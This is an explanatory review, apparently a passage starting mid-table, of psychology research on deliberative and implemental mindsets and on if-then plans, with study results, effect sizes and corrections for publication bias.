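| Study 1: self-esteem | 37.55 | 41.77 | 41.08 |
| Study 1: general optimism | 27.36 | 30.55 | 29.03 |
| Study 2: mood | −1.85 | 3.94 | 11.37 |
| Study 2: self-rating on 21 qualities (84 is average) | 95.91 | 102.90 | 111.89 |
| Study 2: safety from uncontrollable misfortunes | 2.35 | 2.97 | 5.03 |
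| Study 2: safety from controllable misfortunes | 3.41 | 3.10 | 8.26 |

Planners appear more optimistic than deliberators on every measure in the outer columns, and the control group in the middle column shows how much deliberation and planning each contributed to the difference. Self-esteem was four points lower after deliberating than in the control group and no higher after planning, so deliberation accounts for the whole difference. Deliberators felt about as safe from misfortune as the control group, while planners felt safer, especially from misfortunes that people think they can prevent, such as a drinking problem. Only the self-ratings, and mood in the second study, show deliberation lowering the score and planning raising it. The differences in general optimism were not statistically significant.

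The control groups are the weakest part of these studies. Taylor and Gollwitzer tested them together in a classroom, for about ten minutes, and did not assign students to them at random. They later called this a "false economy". Both studies used the same mood scale, and the deliberators' and planners' scores were almost the same from one study to the next, but the control group's score fell from 10.05 to 3.94. Whether planning seems to improve mood therefore depends on which control group the planners are compared with.

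Mood could also explain the other results. Weighing whether to leave one's partner is gloomier than planning to learn an instrument, and people in a bad mood may think less of themselves and their prospects. When Taylor and Gollwitzer adjusted the scores for mood, the effect on perceived safety remained significant in both studies. The effect on self-esteem in the first study was no longer significant, while the effect on self-ratings in the second still was, though the test statistic fell from 16.0 to 5.3. Taylor and Gollwitzer conclude that mood matters little, which seems right for perceived safety but too confident for how people see themselves.

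Keller and Gollwitzer, in *Mindsets Affect Risk Perception and Risk-Taking Behavior* (2017), repeated the second study with a better control group. They randomly assigned 114 German high-school students to deliberate, to plan, or to search for the letter "m" in a Czech text. In a second experiment, 75 people, mostly undergraduates, did a similar exercise and then played a game for money. Each key press inflated a balloon on the screen and added five cents to its value. Players could bank the money at any time, but they lost it if the balloon burst.

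| Average score | Deliberating | Control | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety from all eight misfortunes | 6.89 | 7.21 | 9.13 |
| Safety from the four controllable ones | 5.60 | 6.21 | 7.69 |
| Pumps per balloon (unburst balloons only) | 37.76 | 45.64 | 46.25 |
| Burst balloons, out of 20 | 7.42 | 9.04 | 9.00 |

The students' ratings showed the earlier pattern, but more weakly. For all eight misfortunes together, the three groups differed significantly only after Keller and Gollwitzer adjusted for negative mood. For the controllable ones, planners felt safer than deliberators even without the adjustment. The effect size d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was about 0.5, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. Keller and Gollwitzer had expected 0.69 from the earlier work. Planners also felt somewhat safer than the control group, but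 this difference fell just short of significance until the adjustment for mood. Deliberators did not differ from the control group. The three groups rated uncontrollable misfortunes, such as a terrorist attack, about equally.

In the balloon game, people who had planned behaved almost exactly like the control group, while those who had deliberated stopped sooner and burst fewer balloons. For perceived risk, it was the planners who had differed from the control group. Keller and Gollwitzer say that the behaviour "mirrors" the change in perceived risk, but this is true only of the gap between planners and deliberators.

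The game also casts doubt on the idea that deliberating makes people realistic. The balloons could take between 2 and 116 pumps, with an average of 59. If their limits were spread evenly over that range, the best stopping point would be close to 58. A player who always stopped at 38 pumps would earn about €1.31 per balloon, compared with about €1.42 for one who stopped at 46. Nearly everyone was too cautious, as players of this game usually are, and the deliberators were the most cautious, so deliberating left them worse off. In the light experiment, where people tended to claim too much control, deliberation improved their judgement. Together, these results suggest that deliberation makes people more wary, which is realistic only when they start out overconfident.

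Gagné and Lydon (2001) provide some evidence on the other side. They asked people to forecast whether their romantic relationships would last. Gollwitzer reports that people in a deliberative mindset made more accurate forecasts than those in an implemental one, without being pessimistic. The researchers could check these forecasts against what happened, which nobody could do for students' estimates of their chances of divorce decades later.

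### Choosing without planning

The exercise itself didn't lead anyone to make a choice in any of these experiments, so they don't show whether choosing is enough to make people optimistic. Psychologists have long believed that it is. In 1975 Ellen Langer found that people who had picked their own lottery ticket were more reluctant to part with it than people who had been given one, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

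Klusowski et al. (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 people, publishing their plans in advance so that they could not choose their analysis after seeing the data. They suspected that Langer's subjects might have liked their tickets better, or feared the regret of giving up a winner. In one experiment, some people chose a number from one to six and others received one at random. Everyone could then bet up to 50 cents on their number, and both groups bet 21 cents on average. In another experiment, people who could choose did bet more, 25 cents against 20, but only when some numbers really had better odds than others. This shows that the size of a bet can reveal a difference in confidence.

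When Klusowski et al. asked people to estimate probabilities, a small effect did appear. With three boxes, one of which held a prize, people gave a box they had chosen a 35.6 per cent chance of winning and a box they had received a 32.1 per cent chance. The last two experiments explain this difference. Between a quarter and a third of people believed before choosing that some boxes were luckier than others, even though the experimenters had told them that the boxes were equal. If allowed to choose, such people take the box they already favour. People gave their favourite box no better a chance after choosing than before, so the choice reflects their optimism rather than creating it.

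Picking a lottery number is a very slight commitment and needs no planning, so these results do not refute Gollwitzer and Kinney. But they make it unlikely that choosing alone makes people overconfident, as one simple account of the Rubicon holds. If commitment makes people optimistic, this is probably because they care about the goal or have begun to plan for it. The experiments also show that when researchers compare people who have chosen something with people who have not, any difference may have existed before the choice.

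### Narrower attention

According to the model, people who are carrying out a goal take in less irrelevant information. But the 1987 memory-span experiment found a wider span before a choice and no narrowing after it. Fujita, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007) also point out in *Mindsets and pre-conscious open-mindedness to incidental information* that the women in that experiment were trying to remember the words, so it did little to test how people treat information they have no reason to notice.

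Fujita and colleagues therefore hid the memory test. In the first of three experiments, 46 students at New York University believed they were taking a concentration test that came in a verbal and a spatial version, but there was only one version. One group chose between the two at the start, knowing they could not change their minds. The other group expected to try both before choosing, and were told to keep asking themselves whether the one in front of them was right. The students looked at rows of d's and p's and counted the d's with two apostrophes. Before half of the rows, an unrelated word such as "bone" or "always" appeared in the same place for 0.3 seconds, too briefly for anyone to look away on purpose. Afterwards the students had to pick out these 28 words from a list that also contained 28 new ones.

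The undecided students recognised the words better than those who had chosen, possibly because they had more reason to notice them. They were judging whether a test with verbal material suited them, and the words were part of the test. The other two experiments by Fujita and colleagues make the finding considerably more convincing. They used the written exercise, which gave nobody such a reason to notice the words, and people who had deliberated still recognised more words.

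It is less clear that narrow attention helped the committed students. Gollwitzer argues that people pursue a goal better if they ignore distractions. In the first experiment, the students who had chosen remembered the distracting words less well, but the words slowed both groups down to a similar extent, and those who had chosen were neither faster nor more accurate at counting.

People may recognise fewer words because they never took them in or because they forgot them. In *Visual Attention and Goal Pursuit*, Büttner, Wieber and colleagues (2014) looked for a difference in attention itself with a version of the Müller-Lyer illusion. In the original illusion, a line looks shorter if the wings at its ends point inwards and longer if they point outwards. Their version had both kinds of wings, so each end was marked with an x. Anyone who focuses on the space between the ends and ignores the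 outer wings should see that space as shorter than it is.

Twenty students did both exercises, half of them starting with deliberation and half with planning. After each exercise, they looked at 15 figures and judged whether one distance was shorter or longer than another, though the two were equal. On average, they said "shorter" for 11.10 figures after planning and 10.15 after deliberating. The difference is statistically significant but small, about one figure in 15, and the true difference could plausibly be between 0.15 and 1.75 figures. A second study with a different version of the figures gave a similar result. In a third, Büttner and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they looked at pictures of scenes such as an animal in a landscape. Those who had planned concentrated on the object in the foreground, while those who had deliberated looked more evenly at the whole scene. Eye movements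 are a much more direct measure of attention than an illusion or a memory test.

None of these three studies had a neutral group, so we cannot tell whether planning narrows attention or deliberating widens it. The memory-span results suggest that deliberating widens it.

### Persistence

Optimism and narrow attention are supposed to help people keep going. Brandstätter and Frank tested this in 2002 in experiments that Gollwitzer summarises. People in an implemental mindset worked longer than people in a deliberative one on an unsolvable puzzle and on a self-paced computer task. The difference appeared only when the task was attractive but hard to achieve, or achievable but unattractive.

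The restriction makes sense because a mindset can affect whether a person persists only when she has reasons both to continue and to stop. She has no reason to stop a task that is both attractive and manageable, and no reason to continue one that is neither. In a 1994 master's thesis, I. Pösl had similarly found that an implemental mindset got people started sooner, but only if they had two courses of action to choose between. These results fit the idea that planning keeps people from reconsidering a decision, and they count against the idea that it simply makes them more energetic.

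In a third experiment, Brandstätter and Frank found that people in an implemental mindset gave up much sooner than deliberators if they saw that a task was impossible or that persisting would not be worthwhile. Gollwitzer concludes that their persistence is "flexible and adaptive". The finding distinguishes it from a persistence bias, the tendency to stay with a current goal even when switching would be better, because people with that bias would have been slower to quit.

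But the puzzle in the first experiment was also impossible, and there the planners persisted longer. The difference seems to depend on whether people can see that they are getting nowhere. Optimism could do harm here: if planners overestimate their control when success comes often, as in the light experiment, they may also be slow to notice that their efforts are making no difference. Brandstätter and Frank's results are compatible with planners taking longer to recognise bad news but acting on it quickly once they do.

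Armor and Taylor (2003) had students think about a campus scavenger hunt and then take part in it. Students in an implemental mindset did better than those in a deliberative one. Gollwitzer reports that this was because they were more confident, had more optimistic expectations and thought the task was easy. The comparison is easier to interpret than most because everyone thought about the same hunt. In the usual exercise, deliberators write about a problem and planners about a project, so the topics differ as well as the way of thinking.

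### Going back over a decision

In the experiments so far, the people who deliberated had not yet made a decision. If commitment changes how people think, as it does in the model, those who have already decided should find it hard to weigh the matter fairly again, even when asked to.

Taylor and Gollwitzer tested this in a third study, with 80 male students in Munich. One group named an unresolved problem and thought about what to do. The second named a project that they had decided on but, if they followed the planning exercise's instructions, had not necessarily started. The third named a project that they had already begun. Taylor and Gollwitzer asked the second and third groups whether they had made the right choice or should have refrained from it. All the men thought for as long as they liked, in their own way, and then reported their thoughts.

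| Average number of thoughts | Undecided | Decided | Decided and begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantages | 1.65 | 1.20 | 0.62 |
| Disadvantages | 1.85 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Urging oneself to think it through | 2.15 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| When, where and how to act | 0.38 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Urging oneself to act | 0.04 | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| Irrelevant thoughts | 0.65 | 1.04 | 1.72 |

The undecided men considered both sides about equally. The men who had decided listed five times as many advantages as disadvantages, although the experimenter had asked them to question their choice. The imbalance arose because they listed so few disadvantages; they also listed fewer advantages than the undecided men did. They wandered off the subject more and told themselves to get on with it, which the undecided men almost never did.

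This is some of the best evidence that a decision changes how people think. Nobody in the study had done an exercise, so practice at one cannot explain the result. It also bears on whether commitment comes from deciding or from acting, a question that divides Gollwitzer from the dissonance theorists. The imbalance was about as strong in men who were asked only to name a project they had decided on, whether or not they had started it, as in men who had certainly begun.

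But Klusowski's warning applies here. People generally decide on things that have more advantages than disadvantages. A man who has decided to look up an old friend may mention no drawbacks because there are hardly any, not because he is suppressing them. The undecided men had named problems that were hard because the advantages and disadvantages were close to balanced. Separating these explanations would take a study of the same people with the same goal, before and after they decided. Still, an average of 0.24 disadvantages means that at most one man in four mentioned any, which seems low for projects that were mostly about careers.

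A 2001 study by Gagné and Lydon is harder to explain in this way. They asked people in romantic relationships to deliberate about a decision, either about the relationship or about something else. Those who deliberated about the relationship then rated their partners more favourably, compared with the average person, than did those who deliberated about something else. They even rated them more favourably than did people who had planned how to pursue a goal for the relationship. In a second study, this happened only among strongly committed people. Gagné and Lydon think that deliberating felt like a threat, and that committed people responded by defending the relationship. Gollwitzer calls the evidence "suggestive", which seems fair. If this explanation is right, deliberating about a relationship can make committed people less impartial about it.

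Nenkov and Gollwitzer found in 2012 that people who deliberated about a goal they had already chosen reported more commitment than people who deliberated about one they were still considering. According to Keller and Gollwitzer, the first group was also three and a half times as likely to visit a website with information about the goal. So an exercise meant to open people's minds does not necessarily make them hesitate, though the ratio alone does not show that deliberation strengthened anyone's resolve, since people who have chosen a goal are more likely to look for information about it anyway.

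If Lena lists the pros and cons of Lisbon in October, before she has decided, the list may well make her more cautious, but a list made in March to check whether she is making a mistake may only reassure her.

### Small samples and mixed results

Most of these experiments were small. Keller and Gollwitzer calculated that they needed 34 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.69. If the true effect is nearer the 0.5 they found for controllable misfortunes, groups of that size would detect it little more than half the time, and an 80 per cent chance would require about 64 people per group. Their balloon game had about 25 per group. Fujita and colleagues' first experiment had groups of 24 and 22, and Büttner and colleagues had 20 people in total. Studies this small tend to overestimate the effect when they reach significance.

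The effects also depend on who takes part. Taylor and Gollwitzer mention pilot studies in which the exercise worked less well on first- and second-year students, apparently because they had fewer important decisions to make. Among participants who deliberated in their second study, women rated themselves lower than everyone else did, while men rated themselves much like the men in the control group. Bayer and Gollwitzer (2005) studied which information about themselves people seek out, and found that the mindsets had the expected effect on people with a high opinion of themselves and the reverse effect on people with a low one. These exceptions may be real, but the theory becomes harder to test if it has many of them.

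It is also unclear how long a mindset lasts. In Taylor and Gollwitzer's first study, the differences shrank from one questionnaire to the next, which suggested that the effect was wearing off within minutes. But the questionnaires always came in the same order, and the last one measured general optimism, which may be hard to shift. When they varied the order in the second study, they found no sign of fading. But those questionnaires took only about ten minutes, so they can't show whether a mindset would last through the months Lena will be waiting.

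Keller and Gollwitzer report mixed results from studies that looked at risk in other ways. Hügelschäfer and Achtziger (2014) found that an implemental mindset made women more willing to take hypothetical gambles and men less willing. Rahn, Jaudas and Achtziger (2016) found no effect on risk-taking. Weinstein and Lyon (1999) studied people who were thinking of testing their homes for radon, a radioactive gas. Those who had decided to test thought themselves more at risk than those who were undecided, which is the opposite of what the theory seems to predict. Keller and Gollwitzer reply that this was a decision to take a precaution, and that the proper test would have been how these people judged unrelated risks. Their reply is reasonable, since people probably decided to test because they already thought their homes were dangerous.

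Keller and Gollwitzer's repetition of the risk study is useful because it corrected the worst flaw of the original, but it came from Gollwitzer's own laboratory. Support from other researchers comes mostly from new experiments rather than repetitions of old ones. Puca (2001), for instance, found that people in a deliberative mindset chose easier tasks than those in an implemental one and overestimated their chances less. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones (2002) studied the tendency to like an option more, and its rival less, after choosing it. An implemental mindset strengthened this tendency and a deliberative one weakened it. The whole pattern is unlikely to be an accident, because several groups found differences in the predicted direction, but a large repetition would measure the size of any one effect better than new experiments can.

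## What do if-then plans add to a commitment, and how well do they work?

A person can decide on a goal, feel confident about it, shut out distractions and still not act on it. Psychologists call this the intention–behaviour gap. Lena would be an example if she decided on Lisbon and then, in the preactional phase, never got round to applying.

Researchers have measured the gap between intentions and behaviour in two ways. One is to ask people what they intend to do and check later whether they did it. Paschal Sheeran combined 422 studies of this kind in 2002, and Prestwich et al. (2015) report that intentions explained 28 per cent of the variation in the behaviour of 82,107 people. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53, which is high for psychology, but some of it might reflect habit. A woman who has run every Sunday for years will say she intends to run next Sunday, and she would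 probably run even if she hadn't formed an intention.

The other way is to strengthen the intentions of randomly chosen people and see whether they act differently from the rest. Thomas Webb and Sheeran combined experiments of this kind in 2006. Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer report in *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* (2015) that an average increase in commitment of d = 0.66 led to a change in behaviour of only d = 0.33. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person whose intentions were strengthened ranked above about 75 per cent of the comparison group in commitment, but above only about 63 per cent in behaviour.

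The two results agree closely. If the correlation of 0.53 were entirely due to intentions causing behaviour, a change of 0.66 in intention should change behaviour by 0.66 × 0.53, or 0.35, and the experiments found 0.33. So intentions do seem to affect what people do, but behaviour changes much less than intention does. According to Wieber and colleagues, this is mostly because strongly committed people fail to act, and much less because people do things they never intended. In *If-then planning*, Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer estimate that about half of people exercise as they intend to.

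Gollwitzer (2014) concluded that making people want a goal more is an inefficient way to help them reach it. He recommended having them plan how they will deal with difficult moments.

### From a goal to a plan

The kind of plan he had in mind is the implementation intention, or if-then plan. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011), in *Planning Promotes Goal Striving*, contrast it with the goal intention. Lena's goal intention might be "I intend to hand in my Lisbon application by the end of January". It commits her to an outcome but leaves open what she will do and when. Her implementation intention might be "If I have cleared the table after dinner on Monday, I will open the application form and fill in the first page". It specifies a situation she will recognise and an action she can take immediately.

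"If I have time, I will work on the application" has the same grammar but is hardly a plan, because Lena would have to decide every evening whether she had time. *Implementation Intentions*, a glossary entry on the behaviour-change website The Behavioral Scientist, makes this point with a similar example about studying. People can also plan for obstacles. Lena might decide that if the enrolment office rejects her papers, she will ring the exchange coordinator the same day.

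An if-then plan should affect only what happens in the situation it names, whereas the implemental mindset is supposed to carry over to unrelated matters. This makes the plan's effects easier to test.

### Noticing the moment and acting on it

Gollwitzer's explanation has two parts. When Lena makes her plan, she has to picture the moment after dinner on Monday. That picture then comes to mind easily whenever her goal is active, so she is more likely to notice the moment when it arrives. She has also linked the moment to an action, so when she notices that she has cleared the table, the thought of opening the form should come up at once, and she can begin without asking herself whether she feels like it.

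Gollwitzer calls this "strategic automaticity". Lena makes the plan deliberately, but she starts the planned action much as she would a habitual one. Wieber and colleagues say such a response should be immediate, take little mental effort, and need no further conscious decision.

The first part of the explanation is that if-then plans help people notice the situation they planned for. *Planning and the Implementation of Goals*, an overview of the research, describes an experiment in which people had to find small figures hidden inside larger ones. They found the hidden figures more easily if they had named them in the if-part of a plan for drawing a traffic sign. Aarts, Dijksterhuis and Midden (1999) asked people to collect a food coupon on their way from the laboratory to the cafeteria, and had some of them plan when, where and how they would do it. Everyone first had to tell real words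 from meaningless strings of letters, and the planners were quicker to recognise words that described the situation in their plan. Of the planners, 80 per cent collected the coupon, compared with 50 per cent of the others.

The effect of planning on coupon collection was no longer significant once Aarts and colleagues controlled for reaction times. Wieber and colleagues infer that people remembered the coupon because the planned situation came to mind more easily. This is plausible, but the study did not assign people to react quickly or slowly, so those who thought hardest about their plan may have both reacted faster to the words and remembered the coupon more often.

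Webb and Sheeran tested the second part, the link between situation and action. They had people plan to "press" a button especially fast whenever they saw the made-up word *avenda*. A control group studied the word for 30 seconds so that it would be just as familiar to them. The researchers then flashed *avenda* on a screen for 17 milliseconds, too briefly for anyone to see it consciously, just before the word "press". The planners recognised "press" faster than the control group, and also found *avenda* faster in word-search puzzles.

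A plan can also distract people from another task. In another experiment, people listened to different words in each ear and repeated the ones from one side. They became slower and made more mistakes when the words in the other ear came from a plan they had made the day before, in what they thought was a different study. This supports the idea that the response to the cue is automatic.

Wieber and colleagues describe an experiment on children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder that shows the difference between a goal and a plan. The children played a computer game with 40 rounds. In each round, a red picture appeared, followed up to a minute later by a blue one. They earned 5 cents if they pressed a button at the red picture or 15 if they waited for the blue one, so a child who always waited would earn €6.

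| Instructions | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| Rules of the game only | €3.35 |
| Rules and the goal "I will earn as many points as possible" | €2.82 |
| Rules, the goal and a plan to wait for the blue picture whenever a red one appears | €5.54 |

The first two groups did not differ significantly, so the goal alone had no measurable effect. The plan nearly doubled what the children earned, but unlike the goal, it also contained the winning strategy. The children could have worked out the strategy from the rules, but some may not have. This problem affects many studies of planning, because a person who receives or makes a plan has usually also worked out what to do.

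### The go/no-go experiments

Brandstätter, Lengfelder and Gollwitzer (2001), in *Implementation Intentions and Efficient Action Initiation*, asked whether if-then plans still work when people are mentally preoccupied. They first studied opiate addicts in withdrawal, whose cravings leave them little attention for anything else, and asked them to write a CV before the end of the day. Half of the patients planned when and where they would write it, and the other half planned when and where they would eat lunch. Eighty per cent of the patients who had planned the CV finished it in time, compared with none of those who had planned lunch. Since both groups had made a plan, planning in itself cannot explain the difference.

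The other three studies used a go/no-go task, in which people press a key when they see some symbols and hold back when they see others. In the second study, people with schizophrenia responded faster to a particular number if they had made a plan about it. In the last two, people did the go/no-go task alongside a more important one, which involved meaningless syllables in one study and a tracking task that kept their eyes and hands busy in the other. People who had planned to respond quickly to a critical symbol did so, and they did no worse on the main task than people without a plan. If the plan had worked by making them concentrate harder on the critical symbol, they should have done worse on the main task.

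Later evidence on effort is less favourable. Wieber and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 36 studies in which people had to remember to do something while busy with another task. If-then plans improved their memory by d = 0.45 but slowed them down on the other task by d = 0.22. The planned response, or at least watching for the cue, seems to require some attention.

In *The Best Laid Plans*, Sas, Hamilton and Hagger (2022) used the go/no-go task to test whether plans help disorganised people most. They recruited students who had scored high or low on a measure of "planfulness", the general tendency to pursue goals in an organised way. The students pressed a key for numbers but not for letters. Each drew a card to find out their critical number, which was always 5. Students in the planning group then completed a plan to respond faster to that number, recited the plan five times, had their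 memory of it checked and recited it five more times. Students in the control group wrote the number down five times.

Planning made no detectable difference, for organised or disorganised students. The abstract gives the number of students as 142, but the results cover 208, which is a large sample for research of this kind. The two groups' reaction times differed by less than 3 milliseconds, and the data make a benefit of more than about 13 milliseconds unlikely. Given how much the students varied, that would be about d = 0.35 at most, so if planning has an effect on this task, it is probably not a medium or large one. (The average that Sas and colleagues print, about 31 milliseconds, is far too short for a human reaction. It is probably how much faster the students responded to the 5 than to the other numbers.)

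Sas and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the result: the long rehearsal may have tired the planners, the control group may have learned enough from writing the number down, or the task may have been too easy for a plan to help. They thought of these reasons after seeing the data, but the last is worth taking seriously. Brandstätter and colleagues had given people a second task to test whether plans work under strain, whereas Sas and colleagues gave their students only one task. Their result therefore casts doubt on the idea that a plan speeds up every response, but it is weaker evidence about how plans affect people who are overloaded.

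A different kind of plan helped in a go/no-go experiment. In *Spatiotemporal brain dynamics supporting the immediate automatization of inhibitory control* (De Pretto, Rochat and Spierer, 2017), healthy people who planned how they would hold back when they saw a no-go symbol held back better than people given standard instructions. Holding back is the difficult part of the task, so this result also fits the idea that plans help mainly where people would otherwise fail.

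### Are plans instant habits?

If an if-then plan links a situation directly to an action, making one might be a quick way to form a habit, which normally takes many repetitions. But habits are also inflexible. A man whose office has moved to the second floor may keep pressing the lift button for the fourth, even though he knows about the move and has no reason to go to the fourth floor. A quick, effortless response is therefore not enough to show that someone has formed a habit, and a stricter test is whether they keep responding when the result is no longer worth having.

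van Timmeren and de Wit (2022), in *Instant habits versus flexible tenacity*, ran this test in two experiments, having registered their prediction in advance. People played a computer game in which ice-cream vans with different logos drove across the screen. Each van always delivered the same kind of ice cream. Before every round, the players saw which two kinds would earn them points and which two would lose them points. They then had 600 milliseconds to decide whether to press the space bar for each van.

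After some practice, the players also read intentions aloud before each round. An implementation intention was about the van ("If I see this van, I will press"), and a goal intention was about the ice cream ("For this ice cream, I will press"). In the final test, a banner hid the ice creams, and those from half of the vans had changed in value since training. If implementation intentions create instant habits, players who had used them should have had particular trouble with those vans.

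The first experiment compared 29 people who used implementation intentions with 31 who used goal intentions. The implementation-intention group was more accurate early in training, but the other group later caught up. In the test, both groups did worse on vans whose value had changed, and implementation intentions did not significantly increase this difference. The implementation-intention group did worse whenever the right response was to press, whether or not the van's value had changed. In the second experiment, 30 people used implementation intentions for half of the vans and goal intentions for the other half. In the test, they did worse on the vans they had learned with implementation intentions, again whether or not the value had changed.

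Van Timmeren and de Wit think that the plans drew people's attention to the vans and away from what the vans delivered. They measured what people knew about the deliveries by combining the accuracy of their answers with their confidence in them. In the second experiment, the median score was 56.5 per cent for vans learned with implementation intentions and 92.6 per cent for those learned with goal intentions. People who had learned only "this van, press" could not work out what to do when the value of an ice cream changed, because they did not know which van delivered it.

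The evidence against instant habits is weaker than the evidence for this gap in knowledge. By van Timmeren and de Wit's own calculations, the data from the first experiment favour the absence of extra habit errors by less than two to one, and those from the second hardly favour either side. They also excluded ten people from the first experiment, six of them from the implementation-intention group, for getting fewer than a quarter of the newly valuable vans right. The rule was meant to remove people who had misunderstood the test, but someone with a very strong habit would fail in the same way. In the second experiment they applied the rule only to vans learned with goal intentions, so it is less likely to have hidden a habit there.

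A 2017 experiment by Legrand and colleagues suggests that people do not follow their plans blindly. People stuck to an if-then plan when it meant a short delay or unpleasant noise, but abandoned it when it cost them money. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2025), in *Psychology of Planning*, likewise write of "flexible but tenacious goal pursuit". Van Timmeren and de Wit object that habits also weaken when people are punished for them, so abandoning a plan that loses money does not show that it was never a habit. Their own results suggest that plans are safest for people who already understand what their actions lead to. Lena knows what happens when she fills in a form, so planning it carries little risk, but someone still learning how something works may learn less if she plans her responses too early.

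### How large is the effect?

*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 independent tests, with more than 8,000 participants, and found that if-then plans had an average effect of d = 0.65 on reaching goals. In most of these studies the comparison group also had a goal intention, so this figure estimates what a plan adds to a goal people already have. It is about twice the effect on behaviour that Webb and Sheeran found for strengthening the intention itself.

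The estimate has since fallen. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) combined 642 tests and found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on whether the outcome was cognitive, emotional or behavioural. The Behavioral Scientist reports an average of 0.36 overall and 0.27 for behaviour. It also reports that one correction for publication bias lowers the overall average to 0.35, while another lowers it to 0.15.

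The last column of the table shows roughly how many people would do a task if they had a plan, when half would do it without one. It assumes that people's readiness to act follows a bell curve.

| Estimate | d | Would act with a plan |
|---|---|---|
| 94 tests (2006) | 0.65 | 74% |
| 642 tests, all outcomes | 0.36 | 64% |
| 642 tests, behaviour only | 0.27 | 61% |
| All outcomes, corrected by trim-and-fill | 0.35 | 64% |
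| All outcomes, corrected by robust Bayesian meta-analysis | 0.15 | 56% |

Publication bias arises because researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study that found an effect. Small studies are the most affected, since they reach statistical significance only if their results happen to be large. The average of published studies is therefore too high, and a correction is meant to estimate what it would be if every study had been published.

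Suppose that journals print every significant result but only one in four of the others. The 40 significant studies in print have an average effect of 0.60, and the 15 nonsignificant ones average 0.10. The average of all 55 is 0.46. If we count each of the 15 four times, to stand in for the missing studies, the average falls to 0.30. Nobody knows the true rate of publication, so researchers have to infer it from the published results, for example from a suspicious shortage of studies that just missed significance.

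The two corrections make different assumptions about what is missing. Trim-and-fill assumes that the results of small studies should scatter evenly around the true effect. If there are too few on the low side, it adds mirror images of the unusually high ones and recalculates the average. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis fits many statistical models, which differ in whether they include publication bias and whether they include a real effect, and gives more weight to those that predicted the data better.

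Trim-and-fill tends to correct too little when journals select for significance, so 0.35 is probably too high. The other method can correct too much if small studies have larger effects for good reasons, such as an experimenter checking each person's plan face to face. The best guess is between 0.15 and 0.35, probably nearer the lower end. Even the lower estimate's margin of error, 0.08 to 0.22, excludes zero. But 0.15 is the corrected average for all outcomes. The uncorrected effect on behaviour was already below the overall average, so a corrected figure for behaviour alone could well be below 0.15.

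Effect sizes also vary with how researchers measure behaviour. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites a review of planning and health in which effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 when people reported their own behaviour, and from 0.14 to 0.37 when researchers measured it objectively. People who have made a plan may be embarrassed to admit that they did not follow it.

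### Planning outside the laboratory

Field trials avoid this problem when they use official records. Sheeran and Orbell (2000) sent questionnaires about cervical screening to women at a rural English medical practice and asked some of them to write down when, where and how they would make an appointment. Medical records showed that 92 per cent of the planners went for screening within three months, compared with 69 per cent of the control group. That is an effect of about 0.9 on the scale used in the table above. But only 114 women took part. Half of the women who received the questionnaire did not return it, and those who did were already keen to be screened.

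Larger trials have found much smaller effects. Milkman, Beshears and colleagues (2011), in *Using Implementation Intentions Prompts to Enhance Influenza Vaccination Rates*, tested planning prompts in a mailing to employees about flu vaccination. Without a prompt, 33.1 per cent of employees got vaccinated. A prompt to write down a date raised this by 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A prompt to write down both a date and a time raised it by a statistically significant 4.2 points, or about one extra vaccination for every 24 employees prompted (roughly d = 0.1). Even an effect this small may be worthwhile, since adding a line to a letter costs little.

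The result fits the theory's prediction that a plan works better if it names a more specific situation. But the difference between the two prompts is just 2.7 points and could be due to chance, even though only one prompt had a significant effect.

Nickerson and Rogers (2010) ran a far larger trial, with 287,228 registered Democrats, before the 2008 presidential primary in Pennsylvania. Callers asked people whether they intended to vote, what time they would go, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. According to The Behavioral Scientist, turnout was 43.8 per cent among people assigned to receive a call and 42.9 per cent among those who were not.

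Most people assigned to a call never spoke to a caller. Nickerson and Rogers adjusted for this and estimated that the call raised turnout by 4.1 percentage points among those it reached, again about d = 0.1. (The two figures imply that the callers reached about 22 per cent of people.) The comparison group received no call, so part of the effect may come from the reminder or the question about intentions rather than the plan. The estimated effect was 9.1 points in households with one eligible voter and not significant in households with several. People who live with other voters may already have talked about when to vote.

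Vaccination and voting each require a person to act once, but many goals require action every day. *The Use of Implementation Intentions to Promote Vitamin D Supplementation* reports a trial of one such goal, in which parents planned when to give their young children vitamin D. Almost all the parents strongly intended to do so, but only about half of the children were getting enough. The plans made no significant difference to any outcome, even though this looks like an ideal case for them. The trial was small, so it could have missed a modest effect. Of the 56 parents who still remembered their plan, 31 said it had helped them to start. Without a control group, these answers would have suggested that the plans worked.

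Some of the difference between 0.9 and 0.1 probably reflects the size of the studies, since small trials tend to be noticed only when they find a large effect. But the large trials also tested weaker plans. Writing a date on a letter takes a few seconds and doesn't require anyone to link a situation to an action. Sheeran and colleagues found larger effects when plans had the if-then form and people rehearsed them. The flu letters also went to every employee, including those who didn't want to be vaccinated, whereas most of the women who returned the screening questionnaire wanted to be screened.

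### Do plans need a commitment?

This last difference bears on whether if-then plans help people by making them more committed to the goal or by helping them carry out a commitment they already have. The explanation based on cues and links implies the second. So does the Rubicon model's formula for when a person acts, which multiplies the strength of the commitment by the suitability of the situation.

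We can extend the formula by multiplying by the chance that a person notices a suitable situation and uses it. Suppose a plan raises this chance from 0.5 to 0.8. With a commitment of strength 8, Lena's readiness to act rises from 4 to 6.4. A classmate with a commitment of strength 2 goes from 1 to 1.6, a quarter of Lena's gain, and someone with no commitment gains nothing. If plans worked by creating commitment, the classmate should benefit at least as much as Lena, because the classmate's commitment has more room to grow.

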